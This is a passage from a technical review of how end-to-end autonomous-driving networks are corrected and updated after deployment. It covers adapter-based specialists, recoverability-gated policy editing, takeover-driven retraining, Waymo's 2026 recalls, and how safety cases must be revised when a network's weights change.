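S is the NAVSIM score on a scale from 0 to 1, P is the perception error, and H measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over candidate paths. The driving result counts most, because a collision sets S to zero and adds a full point. R2SE keeps the hardest 1% of scenes, about 1,000 of roughly 100,000. When Liu and colleagues used only the roughly 500 scenes with a score of zero, the final result was almost as good, at 91.2 out of 100 compared with 91.6.

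The specialist consists of six LoRA adapters on the frozen generalist. Liu and colleagues train them by reinforcement learning, scoring candidate paths in a simulation with recorded traffic and raising the probability of paths that score well. They also mix in ordinary driving and keep part of the original imitation loss. Without that loss, the specialist's score fell from 89.7 to 87.9, mainly because the car made less progress.

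On the road, each of the six adapters would produce its own plan. The specialist's plan is the average of these plans, and their variance is the measure of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues fit a statistical curve to the uncertainties in the hard training scenes, then compare the current scene's percentile on that curve with a threshold of 0.75.

In the paper's text, high uncertainty returns control to the generalist, which makes sense if the specialist can't handle the situation, but in the equation and pseudocode, high uncertainty selects the specialist.

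The reported scores fit the equation. The generalist alone scores 87.0. With the threshold at 0.05, the paper lists an "expand rate" of 2.09% and a score of 90.1. If the specialist had driven in only 2.09% of scenes, perfect driving there could have added at most 2.09 points, for a total of 89.1. It must therefore have driven in the other 98%, as the equation implies. R2SE seems to use the specialist where its adapters disagree most, contrary to the stated reasoning, though confirming this would require checking the code.

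At the chosen threshold the rate is 50%, so on either reading the specialist drives in half of the test scenes. Switching scores 91.6, compared with 89.7 for using the specialist everywhere. But a developer who wants to fix late braking for pedestrians would hardly call a correction confined if it were active in half of the scenes. A threshold of 0.95 might be better for a car in service, because the specialist would drive in only about 17% of scenes and the score would still be 90.3.

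Liu and colleagues also report that the share of test scenes in which the score fell was 41% lower with R2SE than with reinforcement learning that retrained the whole planner. On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, R2SE raised the success rate of the TF++ network from 67.26% to 69.54%, a net gain of five routes, but success at merging fell from 58.75% to 53.33%. In another test on difficult routes involving aggressive drivers or accidents, a network called VAD completed 85% of the route on average instead of 58%, but it committed so many more violations that its driving score fell from 44.00 to 41.22.

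### Recoverability policy editing

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, decide when to intervene by estimating whether the original planner would stay safe if it carried on and whether a correction could bring the car back to a situation that planner can handle.

Suppose a van pulls out ahead of the car. If the original planner would brake in time, the method keeps its plan. If the planner would brake too late, but braking earlier and harder would stop the car safely behind the van, the situation is recoverable and the method applies the correction. If no correction could return the car to safety, the method does not start one.

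A small network estimates the first quantity, F, from simulated drives by the original planner. In a drive without a collision or road departure, every moment gets the label 1. In a drive that ends in one, every moment up to the failure gets 0. A second network estimates G, which is

G = 0.99ⁿ

if the correction brings the car back after n steps, and 0 if the car crashes or leaves the road first. A return after 10 steps gives 0.90, and a return after 100 steps gives 0.37.

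The correction starts when F is below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and it stops when F rises above 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 keeps the correction from switching on and off rapidly. While it is active, an added branch of the network shifts the first three seconds of the planned path. Guan and Li train this branch by reinforcement learning, with a reward for returning to situations the original planner can handle, and leave the original weights unchanged.

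They prove that the edited planner avoids collisions after any disturbance that leaves the car in a safe or recoverable state. The proof assumes that F and G are exact and that the car's state and action fully determine what happens next. In the experiments, neural networks estimate F and G. They also trained the network for F on drives of limited length, so a drive that ended one second before a crash would count as safe. The abstract's claim that the technique "guarantees closed-loop safety" under recoverable disturbances therefore applies to the idealised method, not to the system they tested.

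In one recorded scene, the car approaches a red light and a vehicle from the side enters its path. The original planner slows for the light and collides after 14.1 seconds. With editing, the correction is active three times for a total of 2.1 seconds, and the car speeds up and passes with 53 cm to spare. When Guan and Li removed the corrections one at a time, the car collided without the first or without the second, and the clearance fell to 45 cm without the third. This is good evidence that the first two corrections prevented the collision.

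The scene also shows how narrowly Guan and Li define safety. They count only collisions and road departures as unsafe, and they do not say whether the car, which sped up towards a red light, stopped for it.

### Repair and preservation on nuPlan

Guan and Li tested the method in closed loop on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. The original planner was unsafe in 244 of them and safe in 1,464. For comparison, they also used reinforcement learning to update all the planner's weights. The table includes the total number of failures, calculated from their results.

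| Planner | Unsafe scenarios repaired (of 244) | Safe scenarios preserved (of 1,464) | New failures | Unsafe scenarios in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | – | 244 |
| Reinforcement learning of all weights | 111 (45.5%) | 871 (59.5%) | 593 | 726 |
| Recoverability policy editing | 117 (48.0%) | 1,451 (99.1%) | 13 | 140 |

The two methods repaired almost the same number of scenarios, but reinforcement learning caused so many new failures that the total nearly tripled. The abstract reports a 48% reduction in safety incidents, which counts the repairs but not the 13 new failures. With those included, the reduction is 43%.

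The comparison put reinforcement learning at a disadvantage. Guan and Li trained that version only on scenarios where the original planner had failed, and they mention no replay of ordinary driving and no penalty for departing from the original. The network that estimates F needs safe drives for half of its labels, so the edited planner presumably benefited from examples that the reinforcement learning version was not trained on. The experiment is strong evidence that training all the weights on failures alone is destructive, but it doesn't show that a switched correction is better than careful fine-tuning on mixed data. Like ContinualDrive, it leaves out perception.

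Even so, an auditor could check this update much more easily than an adapter that is always active. The car can log each time the correction starts, and any change in driving must begin at one of those times. In the nuPlan test, the correction was active at some point in about 287 scenarios, so the auditor could set aside the other 1,421. Switching off the added branch restores the old planner exactly.

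### Model-based Policy Adaptation

*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) also freezes the original network and adds corrections to the network's path. But the method has no switch, so a correction can apply in any scene.

Lin and colleagues first generate situations that the original recordings don't contain. A simulator reconstructs nuScenes streets in 3D and renders what the cameras would have seen if the car had driven differently. They rotate, shorten or slightly disturb the network's planned paths, let the simulated car follow them, and keep the results that score best. They discard drives that stray too far from the recording, because the rendered images become unreliable there.

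They then train two added networks on these drives. An adapter proposes several corrections to the original path, and a value model predicts how each corrected path will turn out over a longer period. The value model adds up scores for following the route, staying near the lane centre, avoiding collisions and keeping a suitable speed. The car takes the path with the highest total.

The table shows closed-loop results on 70 scenes for three original networks, before and after adaptation. Higher is better in every column.

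| Network | Driving score | Route completed | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 19.4 → 66.4 | 39.4 → 93.6 | 56.9 → 76.4 | 75.1 → 92.8 |
| VAD | 31.9 → 67.0 | 50.1 → 94.9 | 68.4 → 75.4 | 87.2 → 93.6 |
| LTF | 46.7 → 60.0 | 65.2 → 93.1 | 71.3 → 70.8 | 92.1 → 90.9 |

The gains for UniAD and VAD are large. LTF's driving score also rose by 13 points, but its two safety measures fell slightly. LTF's score rose because the car completed more of the route, which also gives it more chances to hit something. A developer who looked only at the driving score would miss the drop in safety.

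Lin and colleagues also report improvements in unfamiliar scenes and scenes with deliberately dangerous traffic. These gains are in average driving, though, and the method does little to preserve particular behaviour. The value model's total includes no reward for staying close to the deployed path, so the model may replace a good plan with one it rates slightly higher.

### What a net gain of 73 scenes hides

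*Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers that count individual regressions. It describes AMPT, a method for training a vision-language-action model. During reinforcement learning, AMPT does not reward unsafe paths, however much progress they make. When all 16 sampled paths for a scene are unsafe, a known safe path provides the training signal instead. Later training rounds teach the planner small improvements and otherwise train it to repeat its current plans. AMPT changes the planner's own weights, so nothing confines its effects once the car is driving.

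Zhang and colleagues selected 658 NAVSIM scenes in which the original model had hit something or left the road in all five of its attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning repaired 367 of these scenes and AMPT repaired 440, a difference of 73. The paired results show what this difference consists of:

| | AMPT fails | AMPT passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning fails | 198 | 93 |
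| Ordinary reinforcement learning passes | 20 | 347 |

AMPT passes 93 scenes that ordinary reinforcement learning fails, but it fails 20 that ordinary reinforcement learning passes. McNemar's test gives a p-value far below 0.001, so AMPT is clearly better on this subset overall. In one of those 20 scenes, however, the score drops from a perfect 1 to 0 because the car leaves the road.

The paper counts these 20 scenes as regressions relative to the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. If the original model were the deployed checkpoint, none of them would be regressions, because it failed all 658 scenes in the subset.

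Finding such regressions would require comparing AMPT with the original model on the other scenes in the benchmark, about 11,480. If AMPT failed 1% of those that the original had passed, there could be more than 100 regressions, compared with the 20 in the table. Zhang and colleagues do not report that count, but they list scene-level results among their supplementary files, which could help others calculate it.

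Their definition of a repair is also generous, since any score above zero counts. One repaired scene scored 0.583 because the car no longer left the road or hit anything but still came dangerously close to a collision. Some repairs may be due to chance. A model that fails a scene 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, and would then pass the next attempt 20% of the time without any training. Running the original model a sixth time would show how many of the 440 repairs could be due to chance.

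### Formal network repair

An older line of work replaces further training with a mathematical solver. Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, choose one layer of a network and solve for new weights that minimise

Σ ‖yₙ − tₙ‖² + δ

where yₙ is the network's output for sample n, tₙ is the original training target, and δ is the largest change to any weight in the layer. The solver must also keep the output within stated limits for every sample from the region under repair. If it finds a solution, the repaired network is certain to respect the limits on those samples.

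The guarantee does not cover the inputs between samples. Suppose a car must brake by at least 2 m/s² for any object 4 to 8 m ahead, and the developer gives the solver samples at 4 m and 8 m. The repaired network might compute its braking as

max(0, d − 6) + max(0, 6 − d) + 1

where d is the distance. That gives 3 m/s² at both samples but only 1 m/s² at 6 m.

The method also doesn't guarantee that the network's other outputs will stay the same. They enter the calculation only through the sum of errors, so the solver will make driving worse in an old scene if the limits require it. Guan and Li's method, by contrast, preserves the old plan exactly while the correction is off, but it doesn't guarantee any repair.

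The solver can't handle large networks because they contain too many ReLUs, on-off units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For each sample, the solver needs a yes-or-no variable for every ReLU from the repaired layer onwards. One of Majd and colleagues' experiments used a network with two hidden layers of three units each. With 200 samples, repairing its first layer takes 1,200 variables. A driving network with a million units would need a billion variables for 1,000 samples, and in the worst case each additional variable doubles the time to find a solution.

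Repairing only the last layer avoids the yes-or-no variables, but the last layer can't separate two pedestrians whose features are identical. The developer would also have to describe the region under repair, and nobody can write down the set of all camera images in which a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

### When the rule is wrong

R2SE and recoverability policy editing replace that description with a learned rule, which can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues never measure how often R2SE chooses the worse of its two planners, although this would be easy because NAVSIM can score both plans in every test scene. They do compare final scores under different thresholds and statistical curves, and the choice matters a great deal. With one simple percentile rule, the score was 87.9, lower than the 89.7 from using the specialist everywhere.

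AMPT has no such rule to test, and Lin and colleagues use a value model instead of one. Their table of driving scores reflects the model's mistakes only indirectly, because a low score can come from either a poor choice by the model or poor proposals.

Guan and Li come closest to measuring the error. They report that the correction was active at some point in 5.81% of the originally safe scenarios and 82.79% of the originally unsafe ones. Since the car drives exactly as before unless a correction starts, these percentages can be combined with the repair counts:

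| Original result | Correction started | Correction never started |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (1,464) | 85 scenarios, 13 of which became unsafe | 1,379 scenarios, all still safe |
| Unsafe (244) | 202 scenarios, 117 of which became safe | 42 scenarios, all still unsafe |

The correction was unnecessary in the 85 safe scenarios, and in 15% of them it led to a collision or road departure. Of the 127 unrepaired failures, 42 involved no correction. Some of these may have been unrecoverable, and in others F or G may have been wrong. In the other 85 failures, the correction may have started too late or been bad.

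Simulation could separate these explanations. Whenever the rule starts a correction, the developer can save the simulator's state and run it forward twice, once with the correction and once without. If the car stays safe both times, the correction was unnecessary but harmless. If it crashes only with the correction, the rule caused the crash. For failures where no correction started, the developer can force one at earlier moments to see whether any would have prevented the failure. Guan and Li did something similar for a single scene when they removed the three corrections one by one.

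Whether an edited planner repairs more failures than it causes also depends on how often the original planner fails. The original failed in 14% of the test scenarios, which included many hazardous situations. If it failed in only 1 in 1,000 scenarios on ordinary roads and the other rates stayed the same, then in 100,000 scenarios the edited planner would repair about 48 of the 100 failures and cause about 890 new ones. Repairs would equal new failures only if the original planner failed in about 1 in 55 scenarios. These figures are not a forecast, because ordinary driving should trigger fewer needless corrections than a test set full of hazards. But a preservation rate of 99.1% could still be far too low for a planner that rarely fails, and the developer would have to measure that rate on scenarios in the proportions found in ordinary driving.

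In an end-to-end network, the rule may also miss the same hazards as the planner. The network that estimates F takes the original planner's internal features as input. If perception misses a pedestrian and those features contain no information about her, F will probably stay high and the correction will never start. R2SE has a similar problem, because its six adapters build on the same frozen generalist and may all produce the same plan, without accounting for her. A rule with its own sensor input would be less likely to fail at the same time as the planner.

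## Updates to driving systems already in use

Most of the corrections described so far were made to research networks. Two preprints from November 2026 describe updates to networks that were already driving production cars, but these updates were tested only in simulation. The best public documents on changes that reached public roads are recall reports, which describe each change in a few sentences.

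### What a takeover teaches

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked with a network of about 140 million weights that runs on production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Ten times a second, the network uses seven cameras and a laser scanner to propose 32 six-second paths, then picks one. Whenever a driver or safety tester took over, the car saved the 30 seconds before and after. Filtering left 11,162 of these segments. The most common reasons for taking over were navigation (35.8%), lane changes (33.5%) and avoiding obstacles (22.3%).

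The simplest way to use such data is to train the network to copy what the car did, but this can also teach it the mistakes that led to a takeover. The training target at any moment is the car's actual path over the next six seconds, so in the six seconds before a takeover, part of the target is the network's own driving. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes three seconds later. The first half of the target then shows the car driving on as if the pedestrian weren't there, and the second half shows the driver's correction. A network that copies this target learns to brake three seconds late. Drivers also sometimes take over when the network's plan was fine, and copying them in those cases makes the network less likely to repeat a good manoeuvre.

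Ren and colleagues therefore create versions of the correction that start earlier. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, the shifted path is

p(s + Δ) − p(Δ)

where Δ runs from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds in steps of half a second. Subtracting p(Δ) makes the path start from the car's current position. With the largest shift, braking for the pedestrian begins after half a second instead of three. But the road doesn't shift with the path, so a swerve that was safe where the driver made it may hit a kerb if it comes 25 m sooner. In two of the four cases that Ren and colleagues illustrate, some shifted paths left the drivable area.

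They add other candidates for this reason, namely the network's 32 plans and three randomly stretched variants of each. A second network, the scorer, learns to rank all of them. In ordinary driving, and after a takeover, it learns to prefer the candidate closest to what the car did. In the six seconds before a takeover, that preference gets a tenth of the usual weight, and the scorer also minimises

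softplus(s_recorded − s_alternatives)

Here s_recorded is the recorded path's score, s_alternatives is a kind of average score for the other candidates, and softplus is a smooth function that is close to zero when the recorded path scores much lower than the alternatives. The takeover counts as evidence against the recorded path but does not show which alternative was right.

The method replaces a training target only in those six seconds, and only if the best candidate outscores the recorded path by more than 0.1. In a sample of training batches, it replaced about 34% of the targets in that window. Ren and colleagues then fine-tuned only the parts of the network that propose and select paths, and the scorer never runs in the car.

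### Results on reconstructed takeovers

Ren and colleagues built the test from takeover logs that they had kept out of training. They turned these logs into 3D simulations in which other traffic followed its recorded movements. The table gives the number of scenes passed, calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed network | Copying the recorded path | Revised targets |
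|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 (70.87%) | 442 (75.30%) | 479 (81.60%) |

Both updates used the same starting checkpoint, data, trainable parts and amount of training, so the comparison is fairer than most in this field. Copying improved results overall, but the network trained this way passed five fewer cut-in scenes than the deployed network. This is consistent with the concern about learning late reactions, though a difference of five could easily be chance. In one scene with a pedestrian, the deployed network braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit her, while the updated network braked earlier, at about 3.8 m/s², and nearly stopped.

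The paper doesn't list individual regressions, but its totals allow for anywhere from 0 to 108 caused by the update with revised targets. Even with 108, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.0002, so the net gain is very unlikely to come from the choice of scenes, provided they are independent. A lucky training run could still explain part of the gain, because Ren and colleagues report no repeated runs. Going from one shifted correction to three raised the success rate by 0.7 points, and going from three to five raised it by another 5.5. This could mean that the longest shifts matter most, or that the results vary a lot between runs.

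It is also unclear how well the scorer chooses paths before takeovers, where the method relies on it. Ren and colleagues tested it on 15,202 frames of expert driving without takeovers, where the method would leave every target unchanged. The paths it chose were on average 1.56 m from the human's, compared with 5.00 m for random choices and 0.33 m for the best candidates available. Nobody checked its choices before takeovers against, for example, an instructor's opinion of what the car should have done.

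The deployed network passed 71% of the scenes even though a human had taken over in all of them. Some of those takeovers were probably unnecessary. But the checks named in the paper cover collisions and invalid output, so a car that missed its turn might still pass, even though navigation was the most common reason for taking over. The test also contains no ordinary driving, so it can't show whether the update made the car worse in situations where nobody had taken over. Ren and colleagues describe their method as suitable for wireless updates but don't report sending one to customers.

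### Lao Siji and the shipped openpilot network

openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system that people use in their own cars. Its network keeps the lane and follows the vehicle ahead, but it accepts no route and can't turn at junctions. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, started from the shipped weights and taught it to follow a route. They froze the image encoder, which has 352.9 million weights, and trained the 16.2 million weights of the planning layers plus an adapter of about 3 million that feeds in the route and the car's motion. The adapter's last layer starts at zero, so before training the network's output is exactly the shipped one's.

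Most of the improvement came from simulated drives in which the car strayed from its lane and a teacher with access to the map provided the steering to bring it back. The teacher provided no instructions to slow down. Braking still depends on openpilot's estimate of the vehicle ahead and a hand-written speed rule, so the training must not degrade that estimate.

Gao and colleagues protect the old behaviour in two ways. Retention samples are recorded scenes with the route and motion inputs switched off, and their training target is the plan that the shipped network would have made. They work like replay, except that the old network supplies the answers. Distillation covers the outputs other than the plan, including the estimate of the vehicle ahead. The weights that produce these outputs are frozen, but they read features that the training changes, so the outputs can drift anyway. The full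 loss is

L = L_path + 3·L_retention + 30·L_distillation + λ·L_clearance

where L_path is the error against the target path and L_clearance penalises getting too close to road edges and obstacles. The second and third terms grow as the new network's outputs move away from the shipped network's.

There is little evidence of how well these penalties work. Leaving out the retention samples changed the driving score by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little to distinguish from chance. The score might not reveal their effect anyway, since the samples are meant to preserve how the network drives without a route, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge they didn't measure. They removed distillation from only one group of samples, again with no clear effect. The estimate of the vehicle ahead did remain useful. Without the speed limit based on it, the number of scenes with an at-fault front collision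 rose from 15 to 76. A more direct test of the penalties would run both networks on the same recordings and compare their outputs.

The final training moved the trained weights by 3.9%, meaning that

‖w_new − w_old‖ / ‖w_old‖ = 0.039

This shows that a useful solution lay close to the shipped weights, and Gao and colleagues reached it in about one GPU-hour of final training. But the car can still drive very differently, since weight distance is a poor measure of behaviour. With the same rule-based speed control, the shipped network scored zero in 247 of 433 test scenes and the retrained one in about 35. The percentage also depends on which weights are counted, and including the frozen encoder would lower it without changing the driving.

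The average score on 433 scenes rose from 0.377 to 0.907. Gao and colleagues had used those scenes to develop their method, which inflated the result, but an earlier version also came third in an NVIDIA challenge that used scenes they hadn't seen. They ran all their closed-loop tests in scenes reconstructed from recordings, and none on public roads.

In 31 of the 35 remaining front collisions where the human driver's timing is known, the simulated car was ahead of where the human had been, typically by two seconds. The other vehicles followed their recorded movements and did not react to the simulated car, but on a real road the other driver might have braked. The scoring also ignores traffic lights, so the tests could miss it if the car had started running red lights.

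Both preprints suggest that a human driver's recorded path is a bad one to imitate once the car is somewhere the driver wasn't. In Lao Siji, imitating the human logs of the simulated scenes lowered the score by 0.071.

### Waymo's flooded-road recall

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns its cars and can update all of them. Its recalls are public because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, publishes the reports manufacturers file. Waymo's reports refer to an "automated driving system" but don't show how much of it is a neural network or whether a fix involved retraining a network.

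On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water, slowed down and drove on. The flood then swept it away, as FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports. The fault was in how the car responded to the water, so better detection alone wouldn't have fixed it.

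Waymo restricted its service the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This makes a car less likely to encounter a flood but doesn't change how it responds to one. The final remedy was still in development when Waymo filed the report on 6 May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas later that month over cars entering flooded streets, so the restriction probably wasn't enough.

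In early May, a Waymo car also blocked traffic in Austin by stopping at water that human drivers were crossing in the next lane, FOX 7 Austin reported. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the same car would have stopped there in March. The stop looks like a possible side effect of an update, but the changes Waymo had described concerned where and when its cars drive.

### The freeway-construction recall

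The second recall covered 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo described the events behind it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended on 2 July. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced what it called operational mitigations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

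Waymo says that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" didn't recognise the construction zone. A car that sees the cones but swerves between them to avoid something else needs a different correction from one that doesn't recognise the zone. Outsiders can't tell from the "and/or" how many of the events had each cause.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. It also changed how cars respond to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo improved its advance information about planned roadworks and gave remote staff more ways to help.

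The public can learn from the report what went wrong, how many cars were affected, when they received the fix and what it was supposed to do. The report has no software version number or test results, and no information on whether Waymo reran the May events with the new software or whether driving got worse in other situations. Because Waymo changed so many things together, even a complete record of later incidents couldn't show which change had helped.

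### Construction zones again in November

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a Bay Area freeway, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to CBS News, the department noted that these incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May.

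Waymo also stopped driverless freeway service elsewhere and filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the remedy is still in development. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a second-hand account of the filings, Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

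These incidents show that the June package didn't eliminate the fault, though it may still have reduced it. Waymo's June report lists 13 events over 38 days in April and May, and the November count is 11 over 40 days. But the first figure leaves out "other events" that Waymo mentions without counting, and freeway driving was restricted for part of that period. These accounts don't give the number of freeway miles driven in either period. Several cars also went wrong on the same day, possibly at the same roadworks, so there may be far fewer independent failures than events.

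Alternatively, the June software may have worked until a later release undid the fix. The accounts of the November incidents don't identify the software version involved, so an outsider can't tell whether the fix was undone or never worked.

The other November recall shows how late the public can learn about an update. In May, a Waymo car stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Other vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and the Waymo car moved off and hit another car. AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September. Waymo finished the rollout on 6 November, according to The Straits Times, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

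### Regulators checking a remedy

In November 2026, NHTSA also opened an inquiry into whether one of Waymo's earlier remedies had failed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The company had already updated the software on all the affected cars. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations NHTSA is examining happened after that update.

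Judging an update by the number of violations requires knowing how far the cars drove before and after it. If a fleet commits 10 violations in 10 million miles before an update and 15 in 60 million miles after it, most of the violations come after the update, but the rate has fallen by three-quarters. NHTSA could still reasonably find the remedy inadequate, since the cars would still be passing stopped school buses.

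Tesla provides a clearer example of a fault tied to one release. In October 2021, it withdrew version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta within about a day, after cars gave false collision warnings and sometimes braked for no reason. It soon released a corrected version and recalled 11,704 cars. Tesla traced the fault to a break in communication between two onboard chips, so identifying the faulty version did not show that a change in the network's weights was to blame. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into a different Tesla remedy, the December 2023 update to its Autopilot driver-assistance system, after cars that had received the update crashed.

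### Why field records seldom isolate one update

Field records are good for discovering faults. The public would not have learned from simulation results that seven cars could drive between cones at the same night's roadworks, or that a car might lose track of an officer it could no longer detect. The records can also show that a fault remains after a remedy, but it is much harder to estimate from them how much an update changed.

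Crash counts alone can mislead because fleets grow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

Rates solve that problem but usually combine data from many software versions. According to Waymo figures reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), which cover 170 million driverless miles, its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Even if that is right, it is very weak evidence about the latest release. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) has a similar limitation. It covers more than 9 million test miles and takeovers by safety drivers over 12 months, during which a company may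 install many updates.

Official descriptions of the software can be just as broad. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, NHTSA identified the system as Waymo's 5th generation. In the freeway recall, that label covers systems produced between March 2022 and May 2026.

Many incidents are never recorded. A California State Assembly paper on driverless cars quotes an assessment that the public reports only a fraction of unplanned stops, partly because many happen late at night, when few people are around to notice. If a widely shared video makes people more likely to report the next incident, the car will seem to be getting worse even if it hasn't changed.

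A developer could avoid most of these problems by installing an update on a random half of its cars and recording the software version with every incident. Both halves would meet the same weather, roadworks and publicity. But serious incidents are rare, so the comparison could take a long time. Suppose the two halves drive equally far, and the old software has 10 incidents while the new one has 5. If the versions were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. To be reasonably confident that a halving was not due to chance, the developer would need about 28 incidents against 14. Waiting for that many might be acceptable for harsh braking, but if the fault were driving into construction zones, half the fleet would have to keep software with a known, dangerous fault while the incidents accumulated.

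## Safety cases and approval rules for updated driving software

Developers normally have to decide whether to release an update before road data can show whether it works, so they rely on other evidence. A safety case uses that evidence to argue that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use, such as driverless trips on certain freeways. It divides this claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence an auditor can check, such as a test result. An update can weaken the argument even if the text stays the same, because the cited test results came from the old version.

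### Finding the claims an update affects

Each piece of evidence depends on certain things staying as they were, such as the network's weights, the position of a camera or a map. Let D(e) be the set of things that evidence e depends on, and U the set of things the update changes. The evidence needs another look if the two sets overlap:

D(e) ∩ U ≠ ∅

Engineers call this search change-impact analysis. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher et al., 2025) proposes sorting the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then planning new evidence for any claim that is no longer valid.

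Suppose a developer retrains its perception model because cars have been driving into closed freeway lanes. The table sorts six claims for two designs. In the first, a separate detector looks for construction zones and passes a readable result to the planner. In the second, perception and planning are trained jointly as one network.

| Claim | Separate detector | Joint network | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
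| The car recognises construction zones in time | Invalid | Invalid | Recognition tests at unfamiliar roadworks |
| The car stays out of closed lanes | Invalid | Invalid | Closed-loop runs through roadworks |
| The car detects other vehicles and people | Valid | Uncertain | Both versions' detections on the same recordings |
| The car drives safely where there are no roadworks | Uncertain | Uncertain | Closed-loop runs in ordinary traffic |
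| The software plans a path within 100 milliseconds | Uncertain | Uncertain | Timing on the car's own computer |
| The brakes deliver the deceleration requested | Valid | Valid | None, if requests stay within the tested range |

The incidents had already shown that two of the claims were false, so the developer needs new evidence for them whatever the design. The designs differ most in the evidence needed for ordinary driving. With a separate detector, the developer can run the old and new detectors on recordings without roadworks. Wherever both give the same result, the planner receives the same input and the old test results still hold. With a joint network, the developer cannot reuse the old results this way, because the plan can change even when every visible output stays the same.

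The developer then compares the two versions. Suppose the deployed checkpoint passes 510 of 600 roadworks scenarios and the new one passes 570, with 66 repairs and 6 regressions. In 3,000 scenarios without roadworks, the pass count falls only from 2,970 to 2,968, with 8 repairs and 10 regressions. But an engineer who watches those 10 regressions finds that in four of them the car brakes hard behind a truck carrying traffic cones.

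*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* builds on the Assurance 2.0 method. In that method, this finding is a defeater, a counterargument that the developer must either answer or openly accept as a remaining risk. The developer could add cone-carrying trucks to the training data and test again. Until then, the claim about ordinary driving remains unresolved.

Comparing the new checkpoint with the deployed version isn't sufficient by itself either. The new checkpoint still fails 30 of the 600 roadworks scenarios. If those failures put the car among road workers, the checkpoint may not be acceptably safe, even if it is much better than the deployed version.

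### Why a joint network leaves few claims alone

In a jointly trained network, almost every driving test result depends on the same file of weights, so changing that file puts nearly all the evidence in doubt. Freezing the planner doesn't solve this, because its old test results also depended on the representation it received from perception. In the stitching experiments, an unchanged planner drove badly when only the encoder was new.

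Separating the claims more neatly doesn't help much, because claims that don't overlap in wording, such as those about pedestrians and roadworks, can still depend on the same weights. *A Scalable Framework* divides the argument by development phase, then under six headings (people, machine, method, material, measurement and environment), to keep claims from overlapping. This should make it easier to find a missing claim or see who is responsible for each claim.

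Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found change-impact analyses tend to be too pessimistic, so engineers renew evidence they could have kept. The pessimism may be justified for a joint network, but if everything is marked as uncertain, the developer doesn't know where to start. The developer could set rough priorities by running both checkpoints on stored recordings and looking for the largest changes in the planned path. This open-loop comparison wouldn't justify closing a claim, because open-loop and closed-loop results often disagreed in ContinualDrive.

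A driving system can be designed so that some safety evidence stays valid after an update. Tests of a speed cap enforced outside the network still count after the weights change. If the update adds a correction that switches on only in some situations, like Guan and Li's, the old results still count for any scenario in which the correction never starts. They don't show how often it would start on other roads.

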